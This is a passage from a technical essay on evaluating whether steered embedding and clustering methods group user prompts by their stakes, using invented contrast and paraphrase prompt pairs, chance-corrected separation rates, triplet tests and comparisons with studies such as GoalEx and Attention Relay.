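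The other sources were six datasets, including chatbot conversations, medical reports and social media posts. McKenzie and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random high-stakes text gets a higher score than a random low-stakes one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). AUROC was above 0.99 on new prompts from the invented set and averaged about 0.92 on the six outside datasets. These are good results, but the researchers had removed ambiguous items from the outside data too. GPT-4o labeled both the invented and the outside data, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for stakes, although human reviewers mostly agreed with its labels.

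On the mental health posts, the probes scored below nearly all the language-model classifiers in the comparison. They wrongly flagged short remarks such as "What's the schedule?" and had trouble with long posts that mixed accounts of depression with ways of coping or with polite, hopeful language. McKenzie and colleagues say they don't know why. One possible reason is that the invented prompts didn't cover psychological harm. Another is that people often write about despair without asking for anything, so the form of the text may have been unfamiliar.

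Handwritten examples also showed that single words could mislead the probes. In one, a user asks whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through "emergency exit doors". The probe classified this as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". The phrase "minor wound" sometimes led to the opposite error, with dangerous situations classified as low-stakes.

Bajwa and Poesio got weaker results from the same data with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Their scores fell by 0.20 to 0.28 when they moved from invented prompts to real chatbot conversations, where their best score was 0.774. McKenzie and colleagues reached 0.95 on these conversations with a 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that model size explains the gap, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, because McKenzie and colleagues' probe on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.887 across the six datasets.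 Bajwa and Poesio also trained on far fewer prompts. Whatever the cause, success on new prompts from the same generator is weak evidence of success on real text, so a test of clusters should include pairs from more than one source.

### Eight prompts and their paraphrases

The following invented prompts cover four subjects. Each subject has a low-stakes and a high-stakes prompt, and each prompt has a paraphrase.

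| Subject | Stakes | Prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen dose | Low | "I have flat feet and a sore back. How much ibuprofen can I take today?" | "With low arches and an aching back, what's my ibuprofen limit for today?" |
| Ibuprofen dose | High | "I have weak kidneys and a sore back. How much ibuprofen can I take today?" | "With bad kidneys and an aching back, what's my ibuprofen limit for today?" |
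| Eviction notice | Low | "My lecturer gave us an eviction notice today. Is it still valid if the date is wrong?" | "The eviction notice from our course tutor has the wrong date on it. Does that make it void?" |
| Eviction notice | High | "My landlord gave us an eviction notice today. Is it still valid if the date is wrong?" | "The eviction notice from our building's owner has the wrong date on it. Does that make it void?" |
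| Index funds | Low | "I want to put my birthday money in an index fund until June. Is that sensible?" | "Would an index fund be a good place for my birthday cash until June?" |
| Index funds | High | "I want to put my life savings in an index fund until June. Is that sensible?" | "Would an index fund be a good place for my entire savings until June?" |
| Bee stings | Low | "A bee stung my hand and now my thumb is swollen. Should I take an antihistamine?" | "My thumb has puffed up after a bee sting on my hand. Would an antihistamine be right?" |
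| Bee stings | High | "A bee stung my hand and now my tongue is swollen. Should I take an antihistamine?" | "My tongue has puffed up after a bee sting on my hand. Would an antihistamine be right?" |

The ibuprofen pair changes the user's vulnerability, since the drug can further damage weak kidneys. The eviction pair changes the decision from how to answer a class exercise to how to respond to the possible loss of a home. The other two pairs mainly change the risk. If the market fell before June, one investor would lose a birthday present and the other would lose most of what they own. After a sting on the hand, a swollen thumb is normal, but a swollen tongue can be a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction.

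Within each contrast pair, the prompts have the same number of words and differ in only one or two of them. The words that differ do not appear in the other subjects. If we train a word-counting classifier on three subjects and test it on the fourth, it must give both prompts in the new pair the same score, because the only words that distinguish them were not in its training data. A larger set can't guarantee this, since words will start to repeat.

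Paraphrasing a prompt changes many more words than raising its stakes from low to high. In the bee sting prompt, raising the stakes changes one word out of 16. A method that groups prompts mostly by wording should therefore split the paraphrase pairs more often than the contrast pairs, which makes it easy to detect.

These pairs aren't perfect. "Lecturer" may make one eviction prompt seem to be about education, and the reader has to guess that the notice is a class exercise. "Life savings" is also a stock phrase in warnings about money. A neutral swap, such as changing "thumb" to "wrist", can help measure such effects because it also changes one body part but leaves the stakes about the same. If this swap puts the prompts in different clusters as often as changing "thumb" to "tongue" does, the method is probably not responding to stakes.

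Now suppose a careless writer tries to make the difference clearer by starting every high-stakes prompt with "Urgent:" and every low-stakes prompt with "Just curious:". The bee sting pair becomes:

- "Just curious: a bee stung my hand and now my thumb is swollen. Should I take an antihistamine?"
- "Urgent: a bee stung my hand and now my tongue is swollen. Should I take an antihistamine?"

Sorting the prompts by the word "urgent" would now separate all four contrast pairs and put the four high-stakes prompts together. If the paraphrases have the same openings, it would also keep every paraphrase pair together. The result would look perfect, even though the sorting ignored the details about the kidneys, the landlord, the savings and the tongue.

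Swapping the openings would expose the problem. The landlord's notice would then start with "Just curious:" and the lecturer's with "Urgent:". If the prompts change groups along with their openings, the clusters follow the openings rather than the stakes. Subtler differences can cause the same problem, for example if only the high-stakes prompts say "please", give the user's age or describe what happened in detail.

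### A checklist for building pairs

1. Write down what each pair is meant to change (the decision, the risk or the user's vulnerability), and include some pairs whose stakes are only moderately far apart.
2. Compare the lengths within each pair and across the whole set. A difference of two words hardly matters in one pair, but it becomes a clue if the high-stakes prompt is always the longer one.
3. Ask readers to rate how worried or urgent each prompt sounds, and rewrite pairs whose ratings differ because of style alone.
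4. Run a word-count baseline. Train a word-counting classifier on some subjects, then have it pick the high-stakes prompt in pairs on other subjects. With 100 pairs, guessing gets between 40 and 60 right about 95% of the time, so a score well above 60 means that the vocabulary leaks.
5. Check blind that people see the same subject. Show each reader only one prompt from a pair, mixed in with prompts on other subjects, and ask what it is about without mentioning stakes. Drop the pair if the two groups of readers name different subjects. The compost and chemical dumping prompts would probably fail this check.
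6. Have people who didn't write the paraphrases confirm that the stakes are unchanged. Kaushik and colleagues used separate reviewers in a similar way for their sentence pairs, with three people judging each one, and discarded about 9% of the data.
7. Add neutral swaps that change as many words as the contrast pairs do but leave the stakes alone.
8. Fix the final set of pairs before running any clustering, and report how many pairs each check removed.

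## What it means for clusters to separate a pair

Once the pairs are final, the first measurement is the separation rate, the share of contrast pairs whose two prompts land in different clusters. If a method separates the ibuprofen and eviction pairs but not the index-fund and bee-sting pairs, its separation rate is 50%.

This number means little by itself, because any clustering separates some pairs. Suppose someone assigned prompts to clusters at random, so that the clusters held shares p₁, p₂ and so on of all the prompts. Two random prompts would both land in the first cluster with probability p₁², both in the second with probability p₂², and so on. Adding these up gives the probability that the two share a cluster, so the probability that they don't is

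1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

| Clusters | Random pairs in different clusters |
|---|---|
| Two, equal in size | 50% |
| Two, with 95% and 5% of the prompts | 9.5% |
| Eight, equal in size | 87.5% |
| Eight, one with 65% and seven with 5% each | 56% |
| Fifty, equal in size | 98% |

A separation rate of 80% is therefore worse than random with eight equal clusters, but would be remarkable with two very unequal ones.

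Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, which tests whether a language model can predict which questions its own forecasts, or another model's, will disagree on. For each event, they pooled 25 predicted questions with 25 that forecasts had actually disagreed on, clustered all 50, and measured the share of clusters that contained both kinds. It was 39.9% for events from the forecasting site Metaculus and 13.4% for basketball games. These shares aren't directly comparable, because the Metaculus questions fell into about 5 clusters per event, against about 20 per game, and larger clusters are more likely to contain both kinds by chance. When the researchers kept the clusters and shuffled the labels, the shares rose to 70.9% and 39.2%. The predictions did worse than chance on both, and by a wider margin on Metaculus.

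Random prompts are still a poor comparison for contrast pairs, because the two prompts in a contrast pair share a subject and nearly all their words. Any sensible embedding puts them close together, so eight clusters that ignore stakes might separate only 10% of the pairs, far below the 87.5% expected by chance for random prompts. A method that separates 60% of the pairs could therefore be responding strongly to stakes even though it scores below 87.5%.

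### Subtracting the paraphrase pairs

Paraphrase pairs provide a better baseline, because stakes can't be the reason when the clusters split one. Subtracting the share of paraphrase pairs that the clusters split gives a corrected rate:

corrected separation = share of contrast pairs split − share of paraphrase pairs split

Suppose there are 100 subjects, each with one contrast pair and one paraphrase pair, and two methods that both have a separation rate of 62%.

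| Subjects in which the clusters split | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Both pairs | 22 | 40 |
| Only the contrast pair | 40 | 22 |
| Only the paraphrase pair | 8 | 15 |
| Neither pair | 30 | 23 |
| Separation rate | 62% | 62% |
| Paraphrase pairs split | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected separation | 32 points | 7 points |

The two pairs on a subject aren't independent, because some subjects lie near a boundary between clusters and split easily. McNemar's test allows for this by counting only the subjects in which the clusters split exactly one pair. If stakes made no difference, the split pair would be the contrast pair about half the time. With Method A, it was the contrast pair in 40 of 48 such subjects. A fair coin gives a result at least that lopsided about three times in a million. With Method B, it was the contrast pair in 22 of 37, and a fair coin gives a result at least that lopsided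 about a third of the time. So Method B's 62% is hardly any evidence that it responds to stakes.

It also helps to give a range for the corrected rate, here roughly 20 to 44 points for Method A and −5 to 19 for Method B. Luo and Chatziafratis calculated ranges for their embedding scores with a paired bootstrap, which resamples the test items with replacement and scores both methods on each sample. A test of stakes should resample whole subjects, because results for prompts on the same subject tend to be correlated. For the same reason, if every subject has two paraphrase pairs, as in the set of eight prompts, the analyst should average the two pairs' results instead of counting them as separate evidence.

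Subtracting the split rate for paraphrase pairs understates the effect of stakes when a method is noisy. If the clusters split 30% of paraphrase pairs, the corrected rate can't exceed 70 points. If noise affects both kinds of pair equally, Method A's corrected rate of 32 points means that stakes separated 32/70, or about 46%, of the pairs that noise would have left together.

Paraphrases change more words than contrast pairs do, so a method that is sensitive to wording could have a corrected rate of zero or less even if it also responds to stakes. The split rate of neutral swaps is therefore worth subtracting separately. A method that splits contrast pairs more often than both paraphrases and neutral swaps has passed a fairly demanding test.

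A corrected rate can also rise just because the baseline falls. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific predictions, the gap below chance in the basketball games shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 points because the chance figure fell. The overlap stayed at about 17%, so the smaller gap doesn't show better prediction. Likewise, a new clustering method might get a better corrected rate by splitting fewer paraphrases, without separating any more contrast pairs. That would be an improvement, but not in detecting stakes, so it's best to report both rates along with the difference.

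### Coming together across subjects

Even a perfect corrected rate doesn't show that clusters track stakes. Putting every text in its own cluster separates all four contrast pairs in the set of eight prompts, but it can be detected because it also separates each prompt from its paraphrase. If each prompt instead shares a cluster with only its own paraphrase, the corrected rate is 100 points, yet the user with weak kidneys and the user with a swollen tongue are still in different clusters.

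Two clusters can also fail by mixing high-stakes and low-stakes prompts. Suppose the first contains the high-stakes prompts about ibuprofen and eviction and the low-stakes prompts about index funds and bee stings, while the second contains the other four. These clusters separate every contrast pair, but each is half high-stakes and half low-stakes. If a developer chose cautious replies for the first cluster and reassuring replies for the second, the model would send the user with a swollen thumb to hospital and tell the user with a swollen tongue not to worry.

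The test therefore also has to check whether prompts with the same stakes share a cluster when their subjects differ. The eight prompts form 24 pairs with different subjects, of which 12 have the same stakes and 12 have different stakes. If the clusters track stakes, the same-stakes pairs should share a cluster more often than the others.

| Clustering | Contrast pairs split | Paraphrase pairs split | Same-stakes pairs together | Different-stakes pairs together |
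|---|---|---|---|---|
| By subject | 0 of 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Every text alone | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Each prompt with its paraphrase | 4 of 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Two clusters, two subjects swapped | 4 of 4 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| By stakes, with health apart from money and housing | 4 of 4 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| By stakes only | 4 of 4 | 0 of 8 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

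The last column is necessary because 4 of 12 same-stakes pairs share a cluster both when two subjects are swapped and when the clusters track stakes within each field. Tracking stakes within a field seems a reasonable result. If the criterion is what could go wrong, kidney damage and a lost home are different answers, so a method could apply the criterion correctly and still put those prompts in different clusters.

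Four subjects are too few for this check. Two clusters can separate all four contrast pairs in only eight ways, one of which is the grouping by stakes, so a method that separated the pairs for irrelevant reasons could get a perfect result one time in eight. With ten subjects, the chance falls to one in 512. The difference between the last two columns is also erratic in small sets. If one subject in four is the wrong way round, the difference drops from 100 points to zero, but if 25 subjects in 100 are, it is still about 24 points.

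Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007) make a similar distinction in *V-Measure*, which compares clusters with known classes. They call a clustering homogeneous if each cluster contains members of only one class, and complete if all members of each class share a cluster. A clustering can be perfectly homogeneous just by putting every item in its own cluster, or perfectly complete by putting all items in one. Their V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

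Even this measure scores tiny clusters too highly. Reichart and Rappoport (2009), in *The NVI Clustering Evaluation Measure*, give an example with 100 items in ten equal classes. One clustering has ten clusters, each with seven items from one class and three from other classes, and its V-measure is 0.587. Putting every item in its own cluster scores 0.667, although all 30 people they asked preferred the ten clusters. For the eight prompts, with high and low stakes as the two classes, putting every prompt in its own cluster scores 0.5. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) found the same bias in a related family of scores, normalised mutual information. Among random groupings of 100 items into two to ten clusters, these scores favoured the groupings with ten. The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance and largely avoids this problem.

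### The triplet test

Clusters give a yes-or-no answer, so two prompts on either side of a boundary count as separated however close they are. A triplet test compares distances instead and doesn't require choosing a number of clusters. For stakes, it would check whether an anchor prompt is closer to a prompt with the same stakes on a different subject or to one on the same subject with different stakes. For example, the prompt about a swollen tongue should be closer to the one about weak kidneys than to the one about a swollen thumb. This single comparison tests both whether prompts with different stakes separate and whether prompts with the same stakes come together.

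The invented embeddings used earlier to explain k-means show how the test works. In the general embedding, the parent's question about an overdose is 3 units from the student's question and 10 from the driver's, so it fails. In the steered embedding, those distances are 8 and 2, so it passes.

Peng and colleagues built the best-known test of this kind, IntentEmotion, which is about customers' intents and emotions and not about stakes. They started with messages from a dataset of bank customers' questions. GPT-4 wrote an optimistic and a frustrated version of each message with the same intent, then changed the intent of both while keeping the emotion. This produced four new messages:

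| | Optimistic | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| Original intent | A | B |
| New intent | C | D |

These four messages make four triplets:

| Question | Anchor | Should be closer | Should be farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which has the same emotion? | A | C | B |
| Which has the same emotion? | B | D | A |
| Which has the same intent? | A | B | C |
| Which has the same intent? | B | A | D |

The test has 12,320 triplets, half for each question. The final score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two questions.

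An embedding that doesn't change with the question passes exactly half of the triplets, barring ties. The first and third triplets contain the same messages, with B and C in opposite roles. A's distances to B and C are the same in both, so the embedding passes one triplet and fails the other. For example, if C is closer to A, it passes on emotion and fails on intent. The same applies to the second and fourth triplets.

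The harmonic mean partly hides this. An embedding that ignores the question and has a success rate of *a* on emotion must have a rate of 1 − *a* on intent, so its score is 2*a*(1 − *a*). That is 50% if it succeeds equally often on both, and less otherwise. In Peng and colleagues' results, e5-large-v2, an embedding model that received no instruction, scored about 30, which corresponds to success rates of about 81% and 19%. Instructor-large, which received instructions, scored about 48. An embedding that ignored the question and had rates of 60% and 40% would also score 48, so the higher score is no evidence that instructor-large followed the question. Luo and Chatziafratis avoid this ambiguity by adding the two rates, which always sum to 1 if the embedding ignores the question. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025), a study of another steering method, kept the harmonic mean.

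Peng and colleagues trained their own models, called InBedder, to answer questions in a few words. These models scored about 85 to 91, which was a large advance in 2024. Instruction-trained embedding models in 2026 do at least as well.

High triplet scores don't guarantee good clusters. Peng and colleagues trained one small model, RoBERTa-large, in two ways. The version trained on general instructions scored 90.3 on IntentEmotion, and the InBedder version scored 91.1. But when they clustered news articles by topic and by location, the general-instruction version scored 21.6 and the InBedder version 51.2 (the harmonic mean of two V-measures, out of 100). Some of the difference may be because news articles are much longer than customer messages. Even so, anyone who plans to use clusters should test them as well as the distances.

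### The closest existing study

*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) combines a separation test with a paraphrase control. The researchers tested whether a model's internal activity is more alike for problems on the same mathematical topic or for problems it solves by the same approach. Topic corresponds to a prompt's subject, and approach corresponds to its stakes. However, the researchers clustered the model's activity while it wrote a solution, not the prompts, and they did not use a stated criterion to steer the clusters.

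After each model solved a problem, the researchers ran the problem and solution back through it and recorded how active each part of the model was and how much that part mattered for predicting the solution's text. They used k-means to sort these records into 5 to 12 clusters, choosing the number by silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated clusters are.

For the separation test, they took 50 problems and wrote two paraphrases of each, plus several versions that requested different valid approaches (130 in all). They then calculated two rates:

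- Shift rate = problems whose approach versions fall in at least two clusters ÷ problems with more than one approach version
- Paraphrase invariance = paraphrases in the same cluster as the original problem ÷ all paraphrases

They decided in advance that a model would confirm their hypothesis if its shift rate was at least 0.50 and its paraphrase invariance at least 0.70. Seven of the eight models met both thresholds. The last column of the table below, which is not from the paper, gives an estimate of the highest shift rate expected from noise alone.

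| Model | Shift rate | Paraphrase invariance | Highest rate expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

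This estimate is necessary because the two published rates measure different things. Paraphrase invariance is measured one paraphrase at a time. A problem counts as shifted if any two of its approach versions land in different clusters, so each extra version adds a chance to shift.

Qwen2.5-1.5B's paraphrases left their cluster 28% of the time. Suppose the requested approach made no difference, and the approach versions left the original cluster just as often, independently of each other. Two versions would both stay with probability 0.72², or 52%, so up to 48% of problems with two versions would count as shifted. Three versions would all stay with probability 0.72³, or 37%, so up to 63% of problems with three would count. These are upper limits because versions that leave may land in the same cluster as each other. The 130 versions average 2.6 per problem. If 20 problems had two versions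 and 30 had three, the overall limit would be 57%, or about 28 of the 50 problems. The reported rate of 0.64 is 32 problems, and luck could easily explain a difference of four. The model met both thresholds, but its result may be mostly noise.

The other results are mostly stronger. Ministral-8B's shift rate is far above what noise would be expected to produce, and all eight models exceed their estimated limits. These results support the researchers' conclusion better than the thresholds do.

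Assuming independence probably makes the estimates too high, because unstable problems are likely to have several unstable versions, which concentrates the shifts in fewer problems. But asking for an approach adds text that a paraphrase doesn't, and the extra text could itself cause shifts. A test of stakes can avoid most of this by giving every subject the same number of contrast and paraphrase pairs and scoring both kinds one pair at a time.

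Goudarzi and colleagues also checked whether problems on different topics clustered together. In a separate clustering of 3,800 problems for each model, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 judged the five most central solutions in each of 225 clusters. Claude found a specific shared approach in 82% of the clusters, compared with 6% of control sets that mixed solutions from different clusters. GPT-5.4 found one in 77% of the clusters and 11% of the control sets. One cluster included problems from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory, all solved by writing equations and eliminating variables. This is like the weak-kidneys and swollen-tongue prompts sharing a cluster. But the judges saw only the most central solutions, so these results don't show how coherent the clusters are near their edges.

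### How many clusters

The number of clusters affects every figure except those from the triplet test. To see how much, suppose an embedding places the eight prompts using two numbers. The first stands for subject: 0 for ibuprofen, 2 for bee stings, 20 for eviction and 22 for index funds. The second is 0 for low stakes and 8 for high stakes. These are the groupings that k-means aims for:

| Number of clusters | Contrast pairs split | Same-stakes pairs together | Different-stakes pairs together |
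|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 8 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With two clusters, the health prompts are in one and the money and housing prompts are in the other. With three clusters, one of these groups is split by stakes, and with four, both are. With eight, each prompt has its own cluster. The embedding is the same in every case, but an analyst who tried only two clusters would conclude that it ignores stakes, and one who tried only four would conclude that it tracks them.

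The triplet test has a similar weakness, even though it needs no clusters. The swollen-tongue prompt is 2 units from the weak-kidneys prompt and 8 from the swollen-thumb prompt, so that triplet passes. But it is 18 units from the eviction-notice prompt, so the triplet fails if that prompt replaces the weak-kidneys one. The test should therefore draw same-stakes prompts from both nearby and distant subjects.

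More clusters usually mean more separated pairs of every kind, including paraphrases, and fewer prompts from different subjects sharing a cluster. An analyst who can choose the number of clusters after seeing the results will often find one that makes the method look better than it is. It is safer to choose the number by a rule that doesn't use the stakes labels, such as the silhouette score. Reber and colleagues built a tree by repeatedly merging the two most similar groups, then picked the number of clusters that stayed the same over the widest range of similarity levels.

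They also cut the tree at many other levels for the basketball games and recalculated the chance baseline each time. The predictions did worse than chance at every level except the finest, where every question is alone and no overlap is possible, so the finding doesn't depend on one choice of level. An extreme clustering can make the test uninformative, though. In three games, the chosen cut left one question alone and put all the others in a single cluster, so shuffling the labels couldn't change the overlap.

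A test of stakes could include results for 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 clusters, and for the number the developer plans to use. If the method tracks stakes, there should be a range of cluster counts at which it separates most contrast pairs, keeps most paraphrase pairs together, and still groups high-stakes prompts on different subjects. If the two kinds of pair split at about the same rate at every count, the method is probably just dividing the prompts into smaller groups.

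The clusters should come from ordinary prompts, and each test prompt should then be assigned to the cluster with the nearest centre. In a set containing only test pairs, half the prompts are high-stakes and every subject appears at both levels, so stakes stand out far more than in real use. A method could detect stakes in that set and still miss them among a million ordinary messages.

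## Whether the stated criterion causes the grouping

Suppose a method is given the criterion "what could go wrong for this user", and it separates most contrast pairs, keeps most paraphrases together, and puts the swollen-tongue and weak-kidneys prompts in the same cluster. The criterion still may not have caused this grouping, because the embedding might place the prompts that way under any instruction, or under none. The developer would then have a useful grouping but no way to steer it, and no reason to expect the criterion to help with other prompts.

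To test whether the stated criterion causes the grouping, the developer can change the criterion and keep everything else the same, including the prompts, the number of clusters and the starting points for k-means. The comparison needs runs with the stakes criterion, a topic criterion ("what is this message about?"), an irrelevant criterion and no criterion. If the stakes criterion causes the separation, the separation should shrink in every other run.

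### How to read the four results

These are invented corrected separation rates, in points, for six methods:

| Stakes criterion | Topic criterion | Irrelevant criterion | No criterion | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3 | 6 | 5 | The stakes criterion causes the separation |
| 45 | 44 | 46 | 45 | The method ignores the criterion |
| 45 | 4 | 42 | 6 | Any instruction that isn't about topic has this effect |
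| 45 | 5 | 43 | 44 | The pairs separate by default, and the topic criterion prevents it |
| 45 | 5 | 20 | 20 | The pairs partly separate by default, and the stakes criterion adds to this |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 | No criterion has much effect |

Four of these methods show a gap of about 40 points between the stakes and topic criteria. A test with only those two criteria would count all four as successes, even though in one of them the stakes criterion has no more effect than an empty instruction. Adding the run with no criterion exposes that case, but detecting the one in which any instruction unrelated to topic breaks up the topic clusters requires the run with the irrelevant criterion.

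The check across subjects needs the same four runs. An irrelevant criterion might split as many contrast pairs as the stakes criterion, for instance by scattering prompts in a way that happens to keep paraphrases together. If only the stakes criterion also groups high-stakes prompts on different subjects together, it has an effect of its own.

High separation under the topic criterion can also come from flawed pairs. For example, a method that splits the eviction pair may be grouping by topic as instructed, because "lecturer" suggests education. It's worth checking every pair that splits under this criterion before blaming the method.

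Using a string of random words as the irrelevant criterion shows whether adding text is enough to change the clusters. But if a language model answers the criterion for each prompt, a real question is better, because random words will produce strange answers. The correct answer should vary across the set but be the same for both prompts in each contrast pair. "What day or month does this message mention?" would work for the eight prompts, since the index-fund prompts mention June and the ibuprofen prompts mention today. A question about tone would be a poor choice, because tone and stakes tend to go together in real messages.

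The criterion is easy to leave out with some methods. In *Agentic Clustering*, the agents look for clusters in the texts alone if the user doesn't describe a grouping. But the user also sets a range for the number of clusters, which has to stay the same between runs. Two of the study's benchmarks contain the same number of assistant queries from one source, but one labels them by 60 intents and the other by 18 domains. Switching from intents to domains changes the number of clusters as well as the attribute, so different clusters wouldn't show that the wording of the criterion made the difference.

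Each run also needs repeating. If two runs with the same stakes criterion differ by 10 points, a 10-point gap between the stakes and topic criteria is little evidence that the criterion made a difference. Because every criterion applies to the same pairs, McNemar's test works here too, comparing the two criteria instead of the two kinds of pair.

### GoalEx and the crossed corpus

Wang and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison in 2023. They called their task GoalEx, for goal-driven clustering with explanations, and their method has three steps:

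1. **Propose.** A language model receives the goal and a random sample of texts, and writes about eight descriptions of possible clusters. It repeats this with other samples until there are roughly 30 to 50 descriptions.
2. **Assign.** A second language model checks every description against every text and answers yes or no. If uncertain, it should answer no.
3. **Select.** An optimiser chooses the required number of descriptions so that each text fits about one of them. A text that fits none costs 1 point, and each extra description that fits a text costs a smaller penalty, usually 0.5. The optimiser looks for the lowest total.

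The goal enters only in the first step, when the first model proposes descriptions. Suppose it proposes "could cause serious loss", "little to lose", "about medicine" and "about money" for the low-stakes and high-stakes prompts about ibuprofen and index funds. Choosing the two stakes descriptions incurs no penalty, because each prompt fits exactly one, and the same is true of the two subject descriptions. A mixed choice, such as "could cause serious loss" with "about medicine", incurs a penalty of 1.5, because it covers the weak-kidneys prompt twice and leaves out the birthday-money prompt. The optimiser therefore avoids mixtures, but grouping by stakes and grouping by subject get the same penalty. If the first model's descriptions stray from the goal, the later steps won't correct them. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the goal was to sort arguments against spanking by type, but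 one of the clusters was for texts that use rhetorical questions.

To test whether the goal controlled the clusters, Wang and colleagues generated a corpus with three independent attributes. It had four topics (such as sport and productivity), four styles (tweet, screenplay, rap and poem) and four languages (English, French, German and Spanish). Language models wrote 16 texts for each of the 64 combinations, or 1,024 in all. The researchers then clustered this corpus by each attribute in turn. The scores below measure how well the clusters match the intended groups, out of 100:

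| Method | Topic | Language | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| LDA (groups texts by shared words, takes no goal) | 28 | 83 | 25 |
| E5 embeddings (given no goal) | 96 | 27 | 27 |
| Instructor embeddings (given the goal) | 77 | 25 | 25 |
| GoalEx | 98 | 97 | 31 |
| GoalEx with stronger models | not reported | not reported | 45 |

Both embedding methods scored at chance on language and style. Instructor clearly failed to follow the criterion, since it received the goal as an instruction and still didn't group the texts by language.

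GoalEx scored 97 on language, compared with 27 for random groups, but LDA scored 83 without any goal. Texts in the same language share words, so a method can sort them by language without being given that goal. GoalEx's result on topic is better evidence that the stated goal causes the grouping. Its clusters matched the topics almost perfectly, and each topic has the same number of texts in each language, so those clusters must be close to chance on language. Changing the goal from topic to language therefore changed nearly the whole grouping, so GoalEx passed the comparison between a target criterion and a topic criterion for language.

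The method scored 31 when the goal was to cluster by style, barely above the chance score of 27. The score rose to 45 when GPT-4 proposed the descriptions and GPT-3.5 assigned the texts. All four descriptions in that run were worded as writing styles, but the clusters matched the real styles poorly. The cluster that best matched the poems was described as incorporating foreign language, so it reflected one of the other attributes even though its description seemed to follow the goal.

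All these models are now old, so the 31 and 45 are weak evidence of what a 2026 model would do. The crossed corpus is still a good design. To test for stakes, a developer could include equal numbers of prompts for every combination of subject, stakes and tone. Clusters that follow either stakes or tone would then be at chance on the other.

When Wang and colleagues applied GoalEx to 12 realistic problems, only 66% of texts fitted any cluster. If a method leaves a prompt out of every cluster, its pair is neither together nor split, so the developer should report such pairs separately instead of counting them as split.

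### Short instructions for embedding models

Pang-Naylor, Manivasagan and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Clustering with LLM-driven Embeddings*, tested whether putting a one-sentence instruction before each message is enough to sort the same messages in several ways. They used three datasets in which every text has two labels, one for its subject and one for something else. They embedded the texts with NV-Embed, a model trained to follow instructions, with prompts as simple as "Identify the topic of this customer support inquiry."

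This table shows how well the clusters matched the label that wasn't about subject, as V-measures from 0 to 1:

| Texts | Target label | No instruction | Subject instruction | Target instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support messages | Sentiment | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Reddit posts | Type of remark | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Stack Overflow questions | Purpose of the question | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

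Without an instruction, the clusters followed subject almost entirely. A one-sentence instruction to group by sentiment made them follow sentiment much more closely, and an instruction to group by subject did not. This is close to the ideal pattern, although the two sentiments were "positive" and "rude", and rude messages often contain words that make them easy to identify. The same technique had almost no effect on programmers' questions, which asked for debugging, implementation or an explanation of a concept.

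The study did not test an irrelevant instruction, but its other results suggest why one would be useful. On the programming questions, the target instruction lowered the match with subject from 0.83 to 0.72 but raised the match with purpose by only 0.02. On the customer messages, with an older embedding model without instruction training, the sentiment instruction lowered the match with subject from 0.80 to 0.61, while the match with sentiment stayed at zero. So an instruction can disturb topic clusters without producing the clusters it describes. In a stakes test, some contrast pairs might split only because of this disturbance.

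Having a language model rewrite each programming question without any sign of the programming language worked, raising the match with purpose to 0.29. Asking a language model to classify the questions directly, with the possible labels supplied, gave 0.46. Deleting the subject may be riskier with stakes. The danger to the user with weak kidneys comes from combining that condition with ibuprofen, so a rewrite that leaves out the drug also leaves out much of the danger. Pang-Naylor and colleagues mention severity as something companies may want to group by, but none of their datasets has a label for it.

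### Present in the embedding but not in the clusters

An instruction works for sentiment but fails for purpose, possibly because the embedding lacks information about purpose, or because that information is too faint to affect the clusters. The best evidence on this comes from Luo and Chatziafratis's method for making embedding models respond to a question without including it in their input.

An embedding model usually combines its representations of the individual words in a text, for example by averaging them. If the average weights every word equally, or uses weights learned for general similarity, it stays the same whatever question is asked about the text. A language model, by contrast, uses different parts of the text depending on the question. It does this through attention, a set of weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next word the model writes.

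Luo and Chatziafratis transfer these weights from one model to the other, and call the method Attention Relay. They give a language model the text, then the question, and ask for a one-word answer. Just before the model would write the answer, they record its attention to each word of the text, adding up the figures within one layer. They then multiply the embedding model's own weights by these:

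new weight of a word ∝ embedding model's weight × language model's weight

The researchers rescale the new weights so that the text's total weight stays the same. They match the weights character by character because the two models may split a text into different pieces.

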